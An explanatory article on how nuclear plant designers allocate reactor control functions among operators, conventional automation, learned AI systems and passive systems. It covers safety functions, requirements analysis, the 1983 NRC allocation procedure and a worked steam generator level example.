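# Allocating functions between humans and AI in nuclear reactor control

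## Reactor control today: functions, plant states and who does what

Function allocation is the step in nuclear power plant design where engineers decide which jobs people will do, which machines will do and which they will share. It is part of human factors engineering, which fits equipment, procedures and work to people's abilities and limits. For most of the industry's history, the machines followed rules written by engineers. Artificial intelligence (AI) instead gets its behavior from training on data, and designers now have to decide which jobs it may do, who monitors it and who takes over if it fails.

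In reactor design, a function is something the plant must achieve, such as removing heat from the core, defined without specifying who or what does it. The agent is whoever or whatever performs the function. It can be a person, conventional automation, an AI system, a passive system (one that works by gravity, natural circulation or pressure difference, without external power) or a physical property of the reactor.

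### The three basic safety functions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, publishes an international standard for reactor design, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016). In teaching slides on its design requirements, the IAEA lists three fundamental safety functions that a plant must fulfil in every condition it can be in:

- control of reactivity, which means keeping the nuclear chain reaction at the wanted rate and being able to stop it;
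- removal of heat from the fuel;
- confinement of radioactive material.

Pressurized water reactors are the most common type in the United States, making up about 65 percent of commercial units according to SlashGear's *What Exactly Is A Nuclear Reactor Used For*. Their heat comes from fission. A uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits into two fragments, which heat the surrounding fuel as they move through it. Each split also releases two or three new neutrons, and the reaction is steady when, on average, one of them splits another nucleus.

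Operators and control systems adjust the reaction with control rods and with boric acid dissolved in the cooling water. Both absorb neutrons, but the boric acid acts more slowly and evenly. The reaction also slows on its own as the fuel gets hotter, because hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting.

Pumps drive water through the core at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at around 300 degrees Celsius. In a heat exchanger called the steam generator, this water heats a second loop, producing the steam that turns the turbine. The core still needs cooling after the chain reaction stops, because the fission fragments are radioactive and keep giving off heat that operators cannot stop. This heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power in the first seconds and still about 1 percent some hours later. In a large reactor, that 1 percent is tens of megawatts.

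The plant has to confine those same fragments. They stay inside welded metal tubes called fuel rods, as Positively Naperville's *Nuclear Notes* (2026) explains for lay readers. The steel vessel and piping that hold the cooling water form a second barrier, and the containment building forms a third. The functions depend on each other, since fuel that goes uncooled for long enough will burst its tubes and then melt.

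### Plant states

A plant state is the condition the plant is in. *Classification of nuclear power plant states* divides plant states into four groups, ordered mainly by how often they occur.

- **Normal operation** covers startup, running at power, shutdown and refueling, all within limits fixed in advance.
- **Anticipated operational occurrences** are events that engineers expect during the life of the plant, such as the loss of a pump or a sudden stop of the turbine. "Disturbance" is the shorter word for them.
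- **Design-basis accidents** are the accidents for which designers size the safety systems. The break of a large cooling pipe is the classic case.
- **Design extension conditions** go beyond that basis. They include the loss of all alternating-current power and accidents in which the core melts.

Designers attach a criterion to each group of plant states. Frequent states must have no radiological consequences or only minor ones, and states with serious consequences must be very rare. As a result, most operating experience comes from states with little or no consequence. Operators may spend their whole careers without meeting a design-basis accident outside a simulator. An AI system that learns from plant records will likewise have years of steady full-power data and almost none from real accidents, so its developers must fill the gap with simulations.

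One event can also take the plant through several states. Losing a pump is a disturbance, but if a relief valve then sticks open, the plant loses cooling water and the disturbance becomes an accident. A person or an automatic system has to detect that change.

### Who does what at present

Three parties share the running of a pressurized water reactor: the control system, the protection system and the crew.

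The control system holds the plant steady. It moves rods to keep the water temperature on target, switches heaters and sprays to regulate pressure, and sets valves to keep the right water level in the steam generators. It does each of these with a feedback loop that compares a measurement with a target and corrects the difference.

The protection system's only purpose is to bring the plant to safety when a measurement passes a fixed limit. Several separate channels, commonly four, measure each important quantity. When two of them show a value past the limit, the system cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. This reactor trip needs no operator approval, but the crew can also trip the reactor by hand. Even this simple action has more than one agent, since automation detects the condition and gravity moves the rods.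 Related circuits start emergency cooling pumps and close valves in the pipes that lead out of the containment.

The crew consists of operators at the controls and supervisors who direct them. In the United States, all of them must hold licenses. They start the plant up and shut it down, authorize tests and maintenance, watch the automatic systems and step in when those fall short. They follow written procedures: normal procedures for planned changes, abnormal procedures for faults such as a failed pump, and emergency procedures for the time after a trip or an accident. *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*, also from the IAEA, assumes that safe operation depends on personnel as well as on equipment and procedures, so it recommends that the written limits include what to do when the plant exceeds them.

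Suppose one of two main feedwater pumps, which return water to the steam generators, stops while the plant is at full power. The water level in the steam generators starts to fall. The control system opens valves to draw more from the remaining pump and, at many plants, cuts turbine power so the plant needs less water. If this is enough, the plant settles at lower power and the crew works through an abnormal procedure. If the level keeps falling, the protection system trips the reactor, and auxiliary pumps start feeding the steam generators so they can remove the remaining heat. The crew then turns to the emergency procedure, which starts with checking that the control rods are in and tripping the reactor by hand if they are not.

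Machines do the fast work, and people check it, find the cause of the problem and choose what to do next. The human work is difficult. Older control rooms have up to 2,500 alarms, according to Dickerson's *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a presentation from the research office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor tripped and the emergency pumps started automatically, as intended. But a relief valve had stuck open, and the operators thought the system held too much water because of a misleading level reading. They throttled the pumps, and about half the core melted. The industry then rewrote its emergency procedures around symptoms and safety functions, so that crews can protect the core before they know what has failed.

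People and machines in this arrangement back each other up. The IAEA calls the general strategy defense in depth. It uses several levels of protection, together with physical barriers, to compensate for human errors and equipment failures. Any new agent in the control room has to fit into those levels without weakening any of them.

### Three kinds of AI that could enter the control room

Conventional automation runs on fixed logic. An engineer can write down the rule ("trip if two of four channels read below this pressure"), work out what it will do for any input and test that it does so. The constants in a feedback loop may come from trial and adjustment, but engineers can still read the rule. In a learned system, the relation between input and output comes from fitting a model to data. The system may pick up patterns that no engineer could have specified, but its developers can justify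 relying on it only within its operating envelope, the range of plant conditions for which they have shown it to work.

Three kinds of AI are candidates, and they differ in what goes in and what comes out.

| Kind | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional automation, for comparison | A few measurements and fixed limits or targets | A trip signal or a command to a valve, pump or rod |
| Learned monitoring and diagnosis | Many sensor readings over time | A warning, a probable fault or an estimate of what a sensor should read |
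| Learned controller | Measurements and a target, such as a power level | A command to equipment, or a recommended one |
| Language-model assistant | A question in plain words, usually with documents to search | Text, ideally with references to its sources |

A learned monitor affects the plant only through whoever reads its warnings, and a missed warning does harm only if everyone relied on getting one. A learned controller acts on the equipment directly, unless its designers limit it to recommending rod movements that an operator then makes. The same model could be used either way, but the allocation of functions between operator and AI would differ, so a description of the software alone is never enough to determine its role.

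Some tools fit more than one category. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes PRO-AID, a diagnostic program built by Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. PRO-AID identifies faults by comparing plant data with physics-based models. A second program lays out the reasoning in a fixed structure, which a language model turns into an explanation for the operators. The structure limits what the language model can output, and the laboratory's press release claims that this eliminates hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in the data). Until the system has been widely tested, it is safer to say that this reduces them. The design is still instructive because it uses the language model only to explain the diagnosis, not to make it.

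### AI at operating plants in late 2026

Most AI at US plants today consists of language models that work on documents. An *IEEE Spectrum* article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) on October 12, reports that AI was offered for nearly all 94 US reactors during the year and accepted for most. The article adds that the language models from the two main suppliers it covers report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations."

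One of the two products is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the California company Atomic Canyon (2026) released to the North American fleet in August after a six-month pilot. Its partners include the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. One part of NIVA answers questions from a library that ranges from NRC guides to EPRI technical reports (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*). The other part searches records of past plant events by meaning as well as by keyword. The second supplier, Nuclearn, counts more than 65 US partners.

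These numbers may overstate how much operating plants use AI. Atomic Canyon announced that NIVA is available across the fleet, which does not show that staff use it daily, and Nuclearn's partners include NuScale, a developer of small reactors, as well as traditional plants. In this coverage, "operations" can mean either the business of running a plant or the physical control of rods and valves. AI has entered only the first, which includes paperwork, searches and maintenance planning.

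Plants also build their own tools. Employees of the utility Southern Nuclear have made assistants with Microsoft's Copilot, and *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) reports thousands of documented uses in maintenance, operations and safety. Diablo Canyon in California was an early example. In *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (The Markup, 2025), a manager there says staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching databases and procedures, and likens the plant's new search tool to a "copilot" but not a "decision-maker." Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, says in the same report, "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now."

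AI is also starting to be used for monitoring. At the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, it flagged badly calibrated sensors before they caused costly power reductions, according to the consultancy blog Verdantix's *Nuclear’s Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI*. The owner, Constellation, is extending the pilot to its other plants and projects savings of $80 million over three years. Savings are a weak measure of a diagnostic tool, whose quality depends on how many faults it misses and how many false warnings it gives. But the case shows AI using live instrument readings, which is closer to control-room work than searching manuals.

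Planned projects continue in the same direction. Atomic Canyon plans to pilot a troubleshooting assistant later in 2026. Nuclearn (2026) has announced decision support for operators that will draw on data from training simulators. POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* reports that Idaho National Laboratory is preparing to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI. A US Energy Department official has set out a vision of less than 5 percent human intervention in normal operation. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told 404 Media that such aims amount to "a concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop." The official's figure is an aspiration, and it doesn't specify what would count as an intervention or what people would do the rest of the time.

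### Where allocation falls in the design sequence

Dickerson defines function allocation as assigning tasks to human or machine resources to use the strengths of each and minimize their weaknesses. For reactors, it is better to define it slightly more widely, as assigning each function, or part of one, to people, automation, passive systems or a combination of these. New designs rely more on passive systems, which do not fit well under "machine resources" because they make no decisions.

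Dickerson sets out a sequence in which engineers first establish what the system has to do and within what limits. They then derive the functions that meet those requirements, break them into smaller ones, and only then allocate them. Afterwards they check whether the system, as allocated, achieves its goals. If a different division would serve better, they reallocate and check again.

The NRC's human factors reviews follow a similar order. They have twelve elements, and the third covers allocation together with functional requirements analysis, which derives the functions from the plant's goals. The first two cover management of the human factors program and a review of operating experience. The six after allocation cover task analysis, staffing and qualifications, the treatment of important human actions, the design of displays and controls, procedures, and training. The last three cover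 verification and validation, implementation of the design, and monitoring of human performance once the plant is running.

The order matters because the later steps depend on the allocation. Engineers need to know which functions the operator has before they can analyze the operator's tasks, and they need that analysis before they can write procedures or plan training. In a new plant, AI can be considered at the third element along with every other agent. In an existing plant, it is added after all twelve elements are complete, and 46 of the 94 US reactors have been running for more than 40 years. A tool that finds documents may not change the old allocation. But once a crew depends on a tool to identify what is wrong with the plant, part of diagnosis has moved from people to a machine, even if no one has returned to the third element to record the change.

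## Working out what the plant must do before deciding who does it

To tell whether a function has moved from people to a machine, engineers need a list of functions that doesn't assume who performs them. Functional requirements analysis produces this list, along with the conditions each function must satisfy. If engineers begin the analysis with "the operator watches the water level," they have already assigned the function to a person and won't consider whether another agent would do it better.

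### Functions, tasks, systems and requirements

Discussions of control rooms often mix up four words. The water level in a steam generator shows how they differ.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Something the plant must achieve | Keep enough water in the steam generators to carry away the reactor's heat |
| Task | What a particular agent does to carry out a function | An operator opens a feedwater valve a little further |
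| System | Equipment that works together | The main feedwater pumps, pipes, valves and their controls |
| Requirement | A condition on the function that someone can check | The level stays within 5 percent of its target |

Functions and systems rarely match one to one. The main feedwater system helps cool the core and produce electricity. If it fails, a separate emergency feedwater system can keep the core cool but cannot keep the turbine running.

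GE Energy Nuclear's *ESBWR Functional Requirements Analysis Implementation Plan* (2007), written for a boiling water reactor, defines a function as an activity or role that a person, structure or automated system performs to fulfill an objective. This definition does not specify who or what performs the function, but it still treats the function as an activity. Defining a function by its result instead also covers cases where nobody acts, such as a chain reaction that slows as the fuel heats.

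Designers set requirements after they identify functions. Rolls-Royce SMR's *E3S Case Chapter 10 Steam and Power Conversion Systems*, which covers the feedwater and steam systems of a small reactor, presents the safety functions that the equipment must deliver and assigns functional requirements to achieve them. The word "requirement" also has a legal meaning. In a safety review of digital controls, NRC staff distinguish the legal requirements in regulations from the "so-called" requirements in engineering standards. A response time that a design team sets for itself is only an engineering requirement unless a regulation or license makes it binding.

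### From plant goals to success paths

The US-APWR is a large pressurized water reactor that Mitsubishi designed for the American market and that no utility has built. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Functional Requirements Analysis and Function Allocation Implementation Plan* (2014) describes how the company would analyze it, working from the top down:

1. State the plant's goals. The US-APWR has two, safety and power production.
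2. List the critical functions, which the plant must maintain to reach those goals. The plan also calls them high-level functions.
3. For each operating mode and condition, identify the success paths. A success path is a combination of equipment and actions that can maintain a critical function or restore it.
4. Break each success path down into sub-functions, systems, key components and actions, such as increasing a flow or reducing a pressure.
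5. Record the signals that show whether the function is needed and whether it is working, and the time available to act.

For power production, the team analyzes only the success path that the plant normally uses. For safety functions, it also analyzes the preferred emergency path. It leaves out what the crew would do if these paths failed, because the plant design already makes those actions manual and task analysis covers them later. This keeps the work manageable, but it gives people the hardest jobs by default, before anyone has compared the possible agents.

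An expert in plant operations prepares the data sheets and a second expert checks them. The engineering manager settles disagreements, and a team that includes human factors, control and risk specialists reviews the result. Much of this work depends on expert judgment, and mistakes can carry through to the equipment. *Draft RIL 1101*, which deals with hazards in digital safety systems, lists failing to identify safety requirements and incorrectly decomposing and allocating safety functions as contributing hazards.

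Designers also have to decide which plant functions to analyze. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, for a Westinghouse reactor, limits the analysis to functions that prevent accidents or reduce their consequences. An early revision of Mitsubishi's *US-APWR Design Control Document* did the same, but the company later added power production. Under the narrower definition, engineers could leave out water level control during normal operation. The wider definition is better suited to AI, because developers will probably first use AI in normal operation, where they have the most data.

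### The signals that go with a function

NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for human factors reviews, calls for a stated purpose and five kinds of signal for each critical function. The table lists these for the function of supplying water to the steam generators.

| Signal that the function is | Main feedwater at full power | Emergency feedwater after a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | The reactor is producing heat and the steam generators are boiling off water | The level is low or the main feedwater flow has stopped |
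| Available | Pumps have power and a supply of water | Emergency pumps have power or steam, and their tank has water |
| Operating | Feedwater is flowing | Emergency feedwater is flowing |
| Achieving its purpose | The level is steady near its target | The level is returning to normal |
| Ready to stop | The reactor is shut down and another system is removing the heat | Main feedwater is back, or another system is removing the heat |

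The plant needs separate signals to show whether equipment is operating and whether it is achieving its purpose. A pump can run and a flow meter can show adequate flow while the water escapes through a broken pipe. At Three Mile Island, a light showed that the relief valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Operators could make the same mistake with AI, because a light that shows a model is running doesn't show whether its output is right.

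At this stage the signals can be as general as "high" or "low." Numbers come later, as engineers learn more about the equipment.

### Holding steam generator level at full power

The figures below are illustrative and roughly match a large plant with four steam generators. At full power, each steam generator boils off about 500 kilograms of water per second, and the feedwater pumps must replace it at the same rate. Suppose the target water level is 50 percent of the level instrument's range, the protection system trips the reactor at 25 percent, and the difference between the two levels is 15 tonnes of water.

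The water level should normally stay between 45 and 55 percent. It must not reach the trip limit during disturbances the plant is supposed to withstand. It also has an upper limit, for example 80 percent, because too much water is harmful.

**Response time.** Mitsubishi defines the time available as the time from when a measurement leaves its preferred value to when the action must be complete. If the feedwater flow falls short by a fraction *s* of the full flow, then

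time available = 15,000 kg ÷ (500 kg/s × *s*).

A 5 percent shortfall in feedwater leaves 10 minutes before the reactor trips. A 30 percent shortfall, which might follow the loss of one of two pumps, leaves 100 seconds. A complete loss leaves 30 seconds. The requirement could therefore be to restore the balance within 60 seconds of losing a pump, which would use up 9 of the 15 tonnes. No valve movement can make up for a complete loss of feedwater, so the protection system and the emergency pumps must handle that case.

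How soon the plant needs an action affects the later choice between a human and automation. According to the *US-APWR Design Control Document*, designers generally automate a safety-related action if the plant needs it in less than 10 minutes.

**Inputs.** The function needs measurements of steam flow and feedwater flow as well as water level, because the level can rise for a while even though the amount of water is falling. This happens when the turbine draws more steam, which lowers the pressure in the steam generator and makes the bubbles in the boiling water expand. A controller that used only the level would then cut the feedwater flow when it should increase it. The two flow measurements show directly whether as much water is entering as leaving. The formula above ignores this swelling, so engineers would check its results on a simulator.

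If the water level in a steam generator is too low, the generator can no longer cool the reactor. If it is too high, water can enter the steam pipes and damage the turbine. Either failure can also trip the reactor, which stops power production and leaves the plant dependent on its emergency equipment. These consequences determine how reliable level control must be and how much testing it needs.

These requirements leave open whether an operator, a feedback loop or a neural network does the job, so engineers can compare all three against the same numbers.

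### Requirements for monitoring

An AI system must first meet the requirements that apply to any other nuclear software. *Digital Systems Software Requirements Guidelines*, which Hecht and Hecht wrote for the NRC, covers accuracy, functionality, reliability, robustness, maintainability and security, among other topics. A learned system must meet additional requirements because engineers can't read its rules.

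In conventional designs, monitoring is often an unstated part of the operator's work. When AI takes it on, engineers have to state it as a function: detect departures from the plant's expected condition early enough for someone or something to correct them. Lee and Kim's *Functional Requirement Analysis for Severe Accident Management Support System* provides a precedent in accident support. It applies functional requirements analysis to a system that helps people manage severe accidents, breaking goals down into means and wholes into parts.

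Suppose a feedwater valve sticks and leaves a 5 percent shortfall that the control system can't correct. A learned monitor should warn the crew. If 10 minutes are available, the crew needs 4 minutes to confirm the warning and decide what to do, and the correction takes 2 minutes to work, then the monitor has at most 4 minutes to detect the fault. A monitor that detects every stuck valve but takes 7 minutes to do so would be useless here, despite its perfect accuracy.

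The requirements for a monitor need a limit on missed events and a way to show that the monitor meets it. If a monitor detects all of 300 independent test faults, its developers can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 percent of faults like those in the test. Since real faults are rare, most of the 300 would come from a simulator, so the claim also depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces real faults.

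A limit on false alarms is better written as a number per month than as a percentage of checks, because a percentage makes them easy to underestimate and the monthly number is what the crew experiences. A monitor that checks the plant once a minute makes about 526,000 checks a year. If 99.9 percent of its checks on a healthy plant correctly produce no alarm, it will still give more than 500 false alarms a year. With two real faults a year, only about one alarm in 260 would be genuine. Keeping false alarms to one a month would require the monitor to be wrong in no more than about one check in 44,000.

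The three requirements are in tension. Developers can usually make a monitor faster or more sensitive by lowering its warning threshold, but it then gives more false warnings. A supplier should have to meet all three requirements at the same threshold and with the same version of the model.

### The operating envelope and what happens outside it

For a learned controller that holds the water level, the operating envelope might cover 90 to 100 percent power with both feedwater pumps running and no tests in progress. It should also include a limit on how fast conditions change. Separate limits for each measurement are not enough, because steam flow and feedwater flow may each be normal but form a combination that never occurred in the training data. The requirements must specify which combinations the developers tested and how the plant will detect conditions outside them.

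The AI's inputs can be invalid even when the plant is well inside the envelope, because a sensor may be stuck, drifting or disconnected. The AI then receives plausible readings that don't match the plant's actual state. Safeguards include comparing several level channels with each other and checking whether the level is changing as the two flows imply. Deposits in a feedwater flow meter can shift its reading slowly over months, so a check that looks only for sudden jumps would miss the error.

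The specification must then define what happens outside the envelope or when inputs are invalid. A learned controller could freeze the valve in its last position, pass control to a conventional feedback loop or only raise an alarm. If the plant has just lost a pump, freezing the valve leaves only 100 seconds before a trip. The requirement should be about the plant: after the AI's output is withdrawn or rejected, the level must stay between its limits until another agent has control. Designers can then test each option against this requirement.

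### Functions that exist only because of the allocation

Giving the level to an AI system adds work that the plant didn't have before. At least four new functions follow:

- **Supervising the AI.** An agent has to compare what the AI is doing with what the plant needs, using signals that show results and not only that the software is running.
- **Detecting its failure.** The plant needs a signal that doesn't depend on the AI, such as an alarm when the level leaves the 45 to 55 percent band. If this takes 20 seconds to respond after the loss of a pump, 80 of the 100 seconds remain.
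- **Taking over.** Another agent has to gain control and restore the balance within those 80 seconds.
- **Maintaining the model.** Replacing a valve or recalibrating a sensor can change the data that the model receives. Someone has to notice, decide whether to retrain it, test the new version and be able to restore the old one.

Each needs its own success path and signals, like any other function. The list could go on forever, since the detector may also fail and so needs its own detector. In practice, the list can stop at equipment engineers can test fully, such as a fixed limit on a level reading, or at a failure the plant can withstand.

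Conventional automation creates extra functions too. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *US-APWR Functional Assignment Analysis For Safety Logic System* covers a design that groups the controls of several components in each controller. One faulty controller could change the state of several components at once, so the company had to analyze where to put each control. NUREG-0711 warns of similar effects when a plant modification puts formerly separate systems under one controller, or makes them share power, cooling water or data connections. An AI system that reads hundreds of sensors across the plant creates many such links.

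It is open to dispute how much of the operators' work in monitoring and backing up automation belongs in the analysis. Under NUREG-0711, designers are expected to consider the operators' responsibility to monitor automation and take manual control if it fails. The early *US-APWR Design Control Document* included both. The 2014 plan moved the actions operators take after a failure into task analysis. Mitsubishi reasoned that its redundant automation would rarely fail completely, and that counting such rare, heavy work would lead designers to automate most jobs and leave operators only as a backup.

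This is a reasonable argument for conventional controls, whose backup channels protect against random hardware faults. It is weaker for AI, because two copies of the same model will give the same wrong answer to the same unfamiliar input, so redundancy doesn't make this kind of failure rare. Before engineers allocate a function to AI, they should account for the work of taking it over, because the allocation may not be acceptable if no one can do that.

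### Can the requirements come before the technology?

A common objection is that this order is artificial, because engineers can't write useful requirements for a plant until they know what equipment it will have and what that equipment can do.

There is good evidence that a reactor's design partly determines which tasks need to be allocated. GE Vernova claims that its BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor, doesn't need active monitoring of critical safety functions to support near-term operator actions in design-basis events. If the claim holds, the choice of reactor has removed a monitoring requirement that other plants have. In *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors*, Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat (2020) expect that human or automated tasks may serve only as a secondary check in very small reactors with passive safety. Even the US-APWR analysis depends on technology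 already chosen, because the team takes its success paths from the existing plant design.

Still, Fleming and colleagues keep the usual order, starting from goals that designers set with input from users, managers and affected members of the public. The most general functions change little between technologies. The Technology Inclusive Content of Application Project's *Mapping Regulatory Requirements to Fundamental Safety Functions*, for instance, uses them to organize licensing requirements for reactors that aren't cooled by ordinary water. Designers can also reallocate a function without changing it. In the US-APWR, Mitsubishi automated the isolation of a failed steam generator, which earlier Japanese plants had left to operators.

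Engineers answer the objection mainly by repeating the analysis as the design develops. GE Energy Nuclear planned three rounds. In the first, engineers identify critical safety functions, outline the emergency procedures and list what the crew must be able to monitor in an accident. The second covers the plant's goals in all operating modes, and the third provides the basis for detailed operating and maintenance procedures. In parallel, engineers analyze each system from its design documents and compare the two sets of functions in a "gap analysis". A function that no system performs becomes an input to the design. NUREG-0711 also calls for engineers to revise allocations as they learn more, and to keep the analysis up to date until the plant is decommissioned.

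Repeating the analysis works best when there is an earlier design to start from. In *Draft Function Allocation Framework and Preliminary Technical Basis for Advanced SMR*, Hugo, Forester and colleagues (2013) found that the effect of advanced small reactors on workload and staffing would remain largely uncertain until experiments provided data. Later that year, in *Development of a Technical Basis and Guidance for Advanced SMR Function Allocation*, Hugo, Gertman and colleagues (2013) lacked detailed designs, so they analyzed the functions of a predecessor, the sodium-cooled Experimental Breeder Reactor-II. They concluded that the method would give a valid framework. Designers of an AI controller can likewise draw on existing reactors for the plant's functions, such as maintaining water levels, but they have hardly any precedent for supervising and maintaining a learned model in a control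 room.

The objection is therefore right about some requirements and wrong about others. Before choosing an agent, engineers can set the level limits and the time available, because these come from the plant. They need a candidate model before they can write the operating envelope and the input checks, and they can identify the functions that the model creates only after that. Revisiting the analysis is risky because a team may relax the plant's requirements to suit a product it already wants. If the crew needs a warning within 4 minutes and the chosen monitor takes 7, the team must change the monitor, the equipment or the allocation. It must keep the 4-minute limit unless the plant itself has changed.

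## Choosing between human, machine and passive system

Once engineers know what a function requires, they can compare the agents that might perform it. The oldest aid to this comparison is a list of what people do better and what machines do better, which the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published in a 1951 report on air traffic control. Engineers still call the approach HABA-MABA, for "humans are better at, machines are better at."

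### The Fitts list

Kim and Kim (2026) reproduce the list in *Development of a New Methodology for Function Allocation in Small Modular Reactors*. The table gives a shortened version.

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
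| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing many facts for a long time and recalling the relevant ones | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and his colleagues wrote only that people "appear to surpass" the machines of their day in some abilities, and that machines appear to surpass people in others. Part of the human column is now out of date. Learned monitors find patterns in hundreds of sensor readings, and search tools retrieve documents from archives that no operator could memorize. A learned controller doesn't fit the machine column well. It is fast and doesn't tire, but its developers can't vouch for its behavior outside its operating envelope.

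A bigger problem is that the list compares single abilities, while most reactor functions need several. Holding the water level in a steam generator takes quick, routine corrections, which favor a machine, and judgment when a level reading looks suspicious, which favors a person. The list has no rule for weighing one against the other, or for jobs that people and machines both do well or both do badly.

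### The 1983 procedure

*The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, by Price and Pulliam, describes a study of projects at the US Department of Defense, whose regulations required designers to allocate functions. Price and Pulliam couldn't find any project that had done so systematically across a whole system. Their company, BioTechnology, then worked with Oak Ridge National Laboratory to develop a procedure for nuclear plants. *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) gives the full procedure. Engineers know it by its NRC report number, NUREG/CR-3331.

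Earlier methods had relied on measurements of human performance that mostly didn't exist, especially for mental work such as diagnosis. The 1983 procedure relies on expert judgment instead, applied in a fixed order. A small team of design engineers and human factors specialists takes one function at a time. Its chair, usually an engineering psychologist from outside both design groups, makes the final decision. The team asks:

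1. Must automation perform the function? The answer is yes if the conditions would harm a person, if the task is beyond human ability, or if a regulation or safety policy requires automation. The team then checks that engineers can build the automation in time, at a reasonable cost and with enough reliability.
2. Must a person perform it? The answer is yes if a law or labor agreement requires it, if the function involves a basic decision such as whether the plant should run, or if automation isn't feasible. The team then checks that a person can do the job.
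3. Which agent would do it better? The team breaks the function into eight kinds of activity: sensing, monitoring, processing information, interpreting it, making decisions, storing and retrieving information, responding and controlling. It estimates how well a person and a machine would handle the demanding ones. If one agent has a clear advantage, it gets the function.
4. Should they share it? Automation might collect the readings and suggest the next step in a procedure, for example, while the operator decides whether to take it.
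5. What settles the remaining cases? Some tasks go to operators because they are on shift anyway and the work keeps them familiar with the plant. Cost, consistency with earlier designs and the crew's preferences decide the others.

If a function fails a feasibility check, the team divides it, redefines it or asks for a different engineering solution. The team also divides a function if its parts suit different agents. It specifies what role a person keeps in each automated function and what support the machine provides for each function assigned to a person.

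The team spends only a few minutes on each of these first allocations, because there may be several hundred of them and it will test them all later. The six tests cover the mental demands on operators, their physical and social needs, the cost, whether the crew is large and well trained enough, whether operators will know enough about the plant, and whether they will find the job satisfying. For most of the tests, the team first considers each function alone and then all the functions that are active in the same plant state, because five tasks that are easy separately may be too much for a crew if they all follow the same reactor trip.

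### The decision matrix and its six regions

Question 3 requires separate estimates of human and machine performance, since a machine isn't necessarily good at a task that people do badly. Pulliam and colleagues plot human performance on the horizontal axis of a chart and machine performance on the vertical axis. Each function is a point, and the region it falls in suggests a decision. In the labels, U means unacceptable, P means preferred, h means human and a means automation. The reactor examples are illustrative.

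| Region | Human and machine performance | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uah | Both unacceptable | Redesign the function, or accept it only as a last resort | Making up for a complete loss of main feedwater by adjusting valves |
| Uh | Human unacceptable, machine acceptable | Automate | Tripping the reactor within seconds |
| Ua | Machine unacceptable, human acceptable | Give it to a person | Deciding whether to restart after an unexplained trip |
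| Pa | Both acceptable, machine clearly better | Normally automate | Holding a pressure steady for weeks |
| Ph | Both acceptable, human clearly better | Normally give it to a person | Planning work around an unusual equipment fault |
| Pha | Both acceptable, little difference | Decide by cost, preference or experience | Starting a standby pump for a routine test |

The axes have no numbers. Each combines many qualities, such as speed, reliability and accuracy, and Pulliam and colleagues saw no sound way to add them up. Two competent teams could therefore place the same function in different regions of the matrix. Each team must state an estimate for each axis, so a reviewer can at least find where they disagree. Legal limits, costs or workers' preferences can also override the decisions in the table.

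### Running steam generator level through the procedure

The answers here apply to the level example from the requirements analysis, where losing one of the two main feedwater pumps leaves 100 seconds before the reactor trips. They illustrate the kind of judgment a team would make.

With a conventional controller, the team has to divide the function. Tripping the reactor and starting the emergency pumps must happen faster than a person can act, so automation is mandatory for those parts. The operator keeps the basic decisions of choosing the target level and switching automatic control on or off.

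The remaining function is the continuous adjustment of the feedwater valve. Operators can do this by hand, and they do when a controller fails, but it needs constant attention and swelling water can mislead them. A feedback loop that uses both level and flow measurements handles these problems better, and engineers can test it thoroughly. The team places the adjustment in region Pa and automates it, with the operator as supervisor and backup.

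Now suppose a supplier offers a learned controller, whose envelope requires both pumps to be running.

| Question | Conventional controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Must automation do it? | Yes for the trip and the emergency pumps, no for the valve | No change |
| Must a person do it? | Yes for the target and the on/off decision, no for the valve | No change |
| Can the machine do it? | Yes, including after the loss of one pump | Yes inside the envelope, unproven after the loss of a pump |
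| Which agent is better at it? | The controller | The controller is better than a person inside the envelope, but may not be better than the conventional controller |
| Does the team need to divide the valve adjustment? | No | Yes, at the edge of the envelope |
| Will operators know enough? | They can learn the rule and predict the valve's movements | They can't read the rule and need another way to judge it |

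The first two answers stay the same because they depend on the plant and on policy. The third changes because a learned controller doesn't have one level of performance for the whole function. When a pump stops, the plant leaves the envelope and the machine's estimated performance drops to unacceptable. Once an alarm has alerted the operator, about 80 seconds remain to understand and correct the problem. A team that considers this too short has to place the function in region Uah and redesign it. One solution is to keep the conventional controller and switch to it automatically when a pump stops.

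The 1983 procedure is weak at choosing between two machines, because engineers pick a tentative technical solution before the team allocates the function, and the matrix has only one machine axis. A team could correctly find that the learned controller is much better than a person without noticing that it is no better than the conventional feedback controller it would replace. Since the plant needs the conventional controller as a fallback, the supplier should have to show what the learned one adds, such as fewer trips or less wear on the valve.

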